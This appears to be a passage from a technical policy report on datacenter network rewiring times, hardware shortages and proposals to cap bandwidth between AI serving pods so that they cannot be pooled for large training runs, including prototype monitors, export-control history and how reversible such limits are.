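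Links between sites cost much more than links inside a building. They need long-distance optical equipment and a fiber route, which may involve permits and digging. If the company already has unused fiber between the sites, technicians could connect the equipment at both ends within weeks. If it doesn't, building the route could take longer than all the work inside the data centers.

The equipment is also scarce. Ciena, a major supplier of long-distance optical systems, entered 2026 with a backlog of about $5 billion, and its chief financial officer called the company "essentially sold out", according to Fierce Network's *Ciena's optical orders soar*. The shortage seems to have grown since then. Typical lead times for optical equipment had risen from about three months to 12–15 months, and some orders took 18 months or longer, according to a white paper that the network operator RETN published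 in November, as reported in EconoTimes' *RETN Says AI Demand Pushed Optical Networking Prices Up About 50%* (2026). The fiber shortage may last until at least 2028.

### Waiting for parts in late 2026

RETN operates long-distance networks, so its figures may not apply exactly to transceivers and switches inside a data center, but those parts are also in short supply.

Lasers are the main constraint on transceiver supply. The chief executive of Lumentum, a leading manufacturer, says its production is sold out through 2028 (Holloway, *Lumentum Shares Jump as CEO Says Orders Sold Out to 2029*, 2026). The Chinese business news service Yicai reports that about 70% of demand for some Lumentum products will go unmet in 2027, and 30% for others in 2028 (*美国光通信龙头Lumentum产能告急*, 2026).

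Switches are also hard to get, though the outlook is less clear. Arista, one of the largest makers of data-center switches, said in August 2026 that tight supply was limiting its sales and might last until 2028 (Wallstreetcn, *Arista Q2业绩超预期并大幅上调指引*, 2026). The headline of Cooney (2026), *Arista hits first $3B quarter as AI networking demand continues*, pointed to signs of improvement that same week.

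Fiber affects the schedule of new data centers. Meta starts designing a site's physical network 12–18 months before the site carries production traffic, because it has to order the fiber so early.

The shortage doesn't affect all companies equally. TrendForce's *AI Boom Sparks Laser Crunch as Nvidia Tightens Grip on Supply Chain* (2025) forecast shipments of nearly 63 million transceivers of 800 Gb/s or more in 2026. The example network's 28,800 transceivers equal about four hours of those shipments, though this only indicates scale because the network's transceivers run at half the speed. A company already building large clusters could probably take the parts from one of those projects and delay it slightly.

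A company without such stocks would have to wait for new parts. NVIDIA has reserved much of the production capacity for one important type of laser, and TrendForce says this has pushed delivery times beyond 2027. Yole Group also reports that strategic customers have reserved capacity, forcing other buyers to look for alternative designs. The largest AI companies can therefore probably rewire a modest fleet much sooner than the quoted lead times suggest, but smaller ones may not be able to.

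### Colossus as a benchmark

xAI's Colossus in Memphis shows how fast a determined company can work when it has the parts. NVIDIA says that the two companies built the facility and its supercomputer in 122 days. The first version had 100,000 GPUs. Training began within 19 days of the installation of the first rack, according to StorageReview. Introl's *xAI's Memphis Colossus*, a vendor's account, adds that xAI doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days.

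The 19-day figure is the best guide to how long network installation takes, but it also covers racks, servers, power connections and testing. It ends when training began, which may have been before all 100,000 GPUs were ready. The 122-day figure includes work on the building and may leave out the time needed to design the network and order its parts.

Colossus has a three-layer network, so at full bandwidth it would have about 300,000 links for its first 100,000 GPUs. At the assumed ten minutes per link, installing them would take 50,000 labor hours. About 70 people working 40 hours a week could do that in 122 days, but finishing in 19 days would take about 460 people. Either number is feasible for a company willing to spend billions of dollars on a cluster, and suppliers can install some cables before the racks arrive.

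A pool of 7,200 accelerators is about 7% of that size. With parts on hand and a good plan, a company could plausibly connect it within two or three weeks. A crowded hall could take longer because the company would have to work around existing racks, while xAI could arrange its racks around the network.

### Is rewiring worth the wait?

Reflection AI's pretraining took about 22 days, and Epoch AI assumed three months for a large run. Changing light paths or software settings takes negligible time compared with either run. Adding a layer of switches could take as long as the shorter run, even with all the parts on hand.

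The alternative is to train immediately over the existing links. Suppose a run would take T days on a well-connected pool, and the existing network lets the pool train at a fraction s of that speed. Waiting D days for a new network leads to an earlier finish if

D < T × (1/s − 1)

For a run that would take 90 days at full speed, the limits are as follows.

| Delay for rewiring | Rewiring finishes sooner if existing speed is below |
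|---|---|
| 1 day | 99% of full speed |
| 6 weeks | 68% |
| 15 months | 16% |

A pool that wasted half its computing power would be worth rewiring if the parts were available, but not if they took 15 months to arrive. In the worst earlier case, 10,800 accelerators with 25 Gb/s each and one rack per copy ran at less than a tenth of their potential speed. Waiting 15 months to rewire that network would still finish the job sooner than running it on the existing one, though the company would do better to use fewer machines, spread each copy over more racks or find a well-connected cluster. Meta notes that new generations of accelerators come out every 12–24 months, so the pool's accelerators could be out of date by the time the run started.

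Rewiring need not interrupt service for long. According to *Understanding lifecycle management complexity of datacenter topologies* (2019), operators usually buy the new equipment and set it out on the floor before moving any existing links. If the servers have unused ports, technicians can also run the cables while the servers answer users. A company that planned a year ahead could finish nearly all the work before pausing service, then need only hours or days for the final connections and tests.

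## Can the network between pods be limited on purpose to prevent training?

Low bandwidth between serving pods is usually a by-product of cost or of how a fleet grew, but some researchers propose imposing it deliberately. Accelerators would have fast links inside a small pod and a very slow connection to everything else, so the pod could serve users but could not usefully join a large training run. Inspectors could check the network without seeing the company's code, weights or data.

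### From fixed sets to a switch

Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 as a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another that nobody can easily network with other chips. The manufacturer would build the restriction into the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal, in which encrypted links between chips could show which ones are connected and, if a law or treaty required it, limit how many can be connected.

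Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, adapted the fixed set to chips already in data centers. In their design, a pod has about 128 chips, and the equipment at its edge has a physical switch with two positions, one for about 1 Mb/s and one for ordinary speeds such as 400 Gb/s. Cameras and visiting inspectors would confirm the switch's position. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high and expect development to take less than two years.

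They derive the lower speed from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model.

1. **Training.** The gradients come to about 810 GB and a step lasts 6.2 seconds, so each pod would have to send about 131 GB/s.
2. **Serving.** A pod of 128 H100s reads about 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kB/s, or 1.5 million times less.
3. **Better training methods.** Suppose that pods exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress them by a factor of 100. Training would then need only 13 MB/s.
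4. **The limit.** To slow even this kind of training by a factor of about 100, they set the limit at 125 kB/s, which is 1 Mb/s.

The gap of 1.5 million shrinks to a small margin by the end, because the limit is only about 1.5 times the estimated serving traffic. Scher and Thiergart call their numbers illustrative and note that loading the model at this speed would take about 75 days, so the switch would have to open periodically, perhaps every 48 hours.

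### The 2026 prototype

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026), a project that Scher supervised, tested the idea on two servers with two A100 GPUs each, joined by 100 Gb/s Ethernet. Software on each server counted the data that server sent and received, and a central system raised an alert when traffic passed a threshold. In a real agreement, the operator would install this software and an outside auditor would check the readings.

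| Workload | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Training an 8-billion-parameter dense model or a small mixture-of-experts model | 2–3 GB/s on average |
| Serving text with Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Generating short videos | Less than for images |

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s, which is above all the serving workloads and at least 2,000 times below training.

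Training the 8-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo, with the servers exchanging results only every 500 steps, cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The system still detected the exchanges, which appeared as bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s.

Detecting a run does not block it. At a hard limit of 1 MB/s, 10 TB would take almost four months to cross between the servers, but 100 GB would take only about 28 hours. The limit might therefore delay a small DiLoCo run without stopping it. It would delay larger models more, because their exchanges are proportionally larger.

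Sarbakysh and Moskvin are fairly confident in their conclusions but less confident in the details. They tested only small models on four GPUs, and their software did not monitor every network port. They left out some techniques that commercial services use, such as caching, and did not test research experiments, which take up a significant share of many companies' chips. Even a compliant server broke the limit when it loaded its model, so a working system would need an exception for loading. An operator could also falsify readings or hide traffic, so any serious version would need tamper-resistant equipment and physical inspection.

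The tests nevertheless show that the basic equipment is simple. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that deploying software like theirs would take a couple of person-weeks. They also report that another group, Amodo, has used programmable network cards to build a limiter for individual server trays.

### How large must a pod be?

Each model in the prototype was served from a single server, so little besides requests and answers passed between servers. Many current models are served across several servers. DeepSeek spread each decode unit over 18 servers with 144 GPUs, and by the earlier estimate each GPU sent roughly 18 GB/s while generating answers. That is about 144 GB/s per server, or about fifty times the training traffic in the prototype. A monitor on each of those servers would have classified ordinary serving as a very large training run.

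Each pod must therefore contain a whole serving unit. A pod of 128 chips would be slightly too small for DeepSeek's decode units, though one modern rack of 72 GPUs can hold a model the size of DeepSeek's. Prefill and decode machines also need to share a pod, unless the same machines do both jobs. The link between Moonshot AI's two clusters carried an average of 13 Gb/s of cache data, about 1,600 times the proposed limit.

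However, a limit at the pod's edge does not affect training within a single pod, and larger pods can do more of it. The table shows how long one pod would take to perform 10^26 operations if each accelerator performs 10^15 per second, as earlier sections assumed. O'Gara and colleagues note that a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above that size.

| Pod | Accelerators | Time for 10^26 operations |
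|---|---|---|
| One NVL72 rack | 72 | 44 years |
| Scher and Thiergart's design | 128 | 25 years |
| Google TPU 8i pod | 1,024 | 3 years |
| Microsoft Maia 200 cluster | 6,144 | 6 months |
| Google Ironwood pod | 9,216 | 4 months |

These original calculations simplify by using one speed for every chip. Maia 200 would probably need about twice as long, but the differences between pods are far larger than that. A limit around each rack would rule out very large runs, but if the limit were around each Ironwood pod, any pod could still finish one in a few months. Google could comply with a 128-chip rule only by dividing its pods, which would remove some of the bandwidth they were built to provide.

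The safe size also changes over time. Faster chips shorten all the times in the table. Scher and Thiergart add that better algorithms may reduce the computation needed to reach a dangerous level of ability. A single rack can already fine-tune a large model or train a small one.

### How tight must the limit be?

A stricter limit slows training more but leaves less bandwidth for serving. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per GPU as an upper estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on current hardware. At two bytes per token, a rack of 72 GPUs would exchange about 1.4 MB/s with its users, which is more than their limit allows. A rack this busy would have to compress its text or slow down.

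*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a 2026 design brief from the company Lucid Computing, proposes a much looser limit of 1 Gb/s per 72-GPU rack. This leaves room for requests with many images, which the brief estimates could bring 30–60 MB/s into a rack. The company has not yet built or tested the design, and an AI system produced the calculations in the brief's appendix.

The table compares the three limits for the earlier example model, which has 740 billion parameters and runs on 150 racks, with one copy per rack. Each step takes 1.2 seconds of computation. The last column allows for better training methods, as Scher and Thiergart do, so each rack sends 14.8 GB of compressed gradients every 100 steps.

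| Design | Limit per pod | Tokens per second, at two bytes each | Slowdown of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 125 kB/s | 62,500 | About 1,000 times |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 1 MB/s | 500,000 | About 120 times |
| Lucid Computing | 125 MB/s | 62.5 million | None, if the transfer overlaps with computation |

A rack serving 720,000 tokens per second would exceed the first two limits. The third would leave the rack plenty of room but would not by itself slow this training run. A limit of 10 MB/s would leave ample room for text serving and still slow the run by a factor of about 12. These results depend on the assumed 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, which nobody has demonstrated for a model this large.

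Lucid Computing partly addresses this problem by aiming only to prevent the training of models much larger than those the racks may serve. In its example, the racks serve models with 6 trillion parameters and someone tries to train one with 60 trillion. The larger model's training state would fill the memory of 16 to 36 racks, so activations would have to cross between racks for every token, even if copies of the model rarely exchanged gradients. Its brief also requires equipment that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it hard for one rack to pass its results to a particular other rack.

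The brief estimates that training would take at least 350 times as long with both measures in place. Doubling the bandwidth limit would halve that factor. The estimate does not apply to models that fit in one rack.

The design would also restrict legitimate work. The racks could only answer requests, so any web searches or programs that a model starts would have to run elsewhere. Engineers could not fine-tune models or debug software on them in the usual way.

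### Will training methods outgrow the limit?

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) doubt that interconnect limits will remain useful for long, although they favor a global mechanism for pausing large training runs. They cite Google DeepMind research in which models trained with a hundredth of the usual bandwidth achieved similar results. They conclude that governments should use such limits only alongside measures that track or cap total computing.

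Scher and Thiergart had already allowed for a much larger reduction in communication when they proposed their limit in 2024. Their factor of 10,000 multiplies two results, which they acknowledge is imprecise. The first, a factor of 100, comes from experiments with DiLoCo and similar methods. A model with 150 million parameters learned about as well with 500 steps between exchanges as with ordinary training, while one with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly worse with 125 steps. The second comes from a method that compressed gradients 117-fold during fine-tuning, not training from scratch.

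The paper also considers a pipeline in which each of 128 pods holds part of a very large model. If the pods pass vectors of 5,000 numbers to each other, a 1 Mb/s limit allows 12.5 tokens per second. Compressing the vectors 100-fold would raise this to 1,250 tokens per second, still about 2,000 times slower than Meta's training of Llama.

The evidence supports a strict limit on bandwidth between pods for now. Experiments on models with about a billion parameters are weak evidence for or against similar savings in communication for models a thousand times larger. Scher and Thiergart expect sending gradients to keep requiring more bandwidth than sending tokens, but think the limit may have to change as methods improve. Any agreement would need a procedure for lowering the limit, and each reduction would leave less bandwidth for serving.

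### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

A more basic objection is that training may come to consist mostly of inference. In the earlier estimate for Reflection AI's Beam, rollouts took 56% of the GPU-days. Scher and Thiergart write that interconnect limits would not stop a developer from generating training data in this way, and might slow development only slightly if weight updates needed a small share of the computing. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the question to future work.

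The limit would still obstruct one part of reinforcement learning. Rollouts are small enough to leave a pod easily, but the pod also needs new weights after every update. The example model's weights take up 740 GB at one byte each. A rack would need more than eight days to receive them at 1 MB/s, or about 1.6 hours at 1 Gb/s, while the earlier example had an update every ten minutes. Sending only the weights that changed could shrink an update to about 19 GB, by the earlier estimate, but this would still take about five hours at 1 MB/s.

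An agreement would therefore need to control how often operators may load new weights, because this obstacle would disappear if they could open the switch whenever they wanted to load a model. At Scher and Thiergart's example rate of once every 48 hours, the servers would generate rollouts with weights much older than the trainer's. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest sending weights through a trusted server first, where the auditor could confirm that the model is permitted.

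Limiting the network between pods would leave two kinds of work largely unaffected. One is generating synthetic training data with a fixed model, which can run for months without new weights. The other is reinforcement learning with the trainer and the rollout machines in the same pod, since the weights never leave the pod. By the earlier estimate, a rack could hold a trainer for a substantial run, but it would have little capacity left for rollouts, so training would be slow.

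### Export rules and the H800

The United States has already tried limiting the links between chips, for a different purpose. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The main rule covered chips that exceeded a certain arithmetic speed and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Its NVLink bandwidth was 400 GB/s instead of the H100's 900, according to Zhao and colleagues.

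In October 2023 the government dropped the bandwidth test and began restricting chips based on their arithmetic performance, including performance relative to chip area. The new rule also covered the H800. NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, had fast links but much less computing power. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), the H20 was the most powerful chip that Chinese companies could legally buy until a new policy allowed sales of the H200, which by one estimate is six times as powerful.

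DeepSeek's engineers adapted the training of V3 to the H800's slower links.

- They avoided tensor parallelism in training, because it needs the most bandwidth inside a server.
- They divided the 256 experts in each layer into eight groups and placed each group on one server, so that they could apply the four-server routing limit described earlier.
- They scheduled calculations so that data could move between experts at the same time. This took up to 20 of each GPU's processing units, leaving fewer for the model itself.

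DeepSeek's success shows that good engineers can train a strong model when the links inside a server have less than half their usual bandwidth. It is weak evidence about interconnect limits between pods, because the export rule did not slow the network between DeepSeek's servers. Each server had eight 400 Gb/s network cards, which Zhao and colleagues say helped make up for the slower NVLink. Together these cards provided 400 GB/s, 400,000 times the limit Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose.

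The run also doesn't show that the restriction was harmless, because DeepSeek published no matching run on H100s that would measure the effect of the slower links. Zhao and colleagues say that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster far smaller than its network design allowed.

Unlike the pod proposals, the 2022 rule limited each chip's bandwidth but not the number of chips a buyer could connect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that export controls provide no way to stop buyers from combining many weaker chips.

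Another US measure, the 2023 executive order, used network speed as a threshold for mandatory reporting but did not limit bandwidth. It covered cloud clusters with more than 100 Gb/s of networking and 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 accelerators at the speed assumed here. A later order revoked it in January 2025.

### A closed switch or a missing cable

If the fast cables are already in place, a company or government that wants to end an agreed limit only has to move the switch. It could have its pods back on one fabric within hours and then begin testing them for a large run. Scher and Thiergart compare this risk to the US withdrawal from the nuclear agreement with Iran. They also see an advantage in a limit that is easy to reverse, because countries may be more willing to sign an agreement they can leave. If large training runs later proved safe, the signatories could restore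 the bandwidth.

Missing cables take longer to replace. By the estimates in the previous section, connecting 100 racks would take weeks with all the parts on hand, and often a year or more if the company had to order them. Other countries would have that much longer to respond, if they noticed. But if pods have low-bandwidth links only because the owner wanted to save money, no inspector is watching, and the owner may add switches and fiber without telling anyone. An agreement could combine the delay with inspection by requiring operators to remove the fast cables as well as close the switch. Loading new models would then be slower, and large companies with stocks of parts could still reconnect their pods sooner than others.

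Limits built into the chips would be harder to reverse. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect them to take years to develop, whereas restrictions on cables could start soon. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to be in enough chips. For treaties, he recommends designs that reveal tampering over designs that try to make it impossible. By that standard, a switch under a camera could be adequate even though anyone in the room can move it, if the other side sees it move and has time to act.
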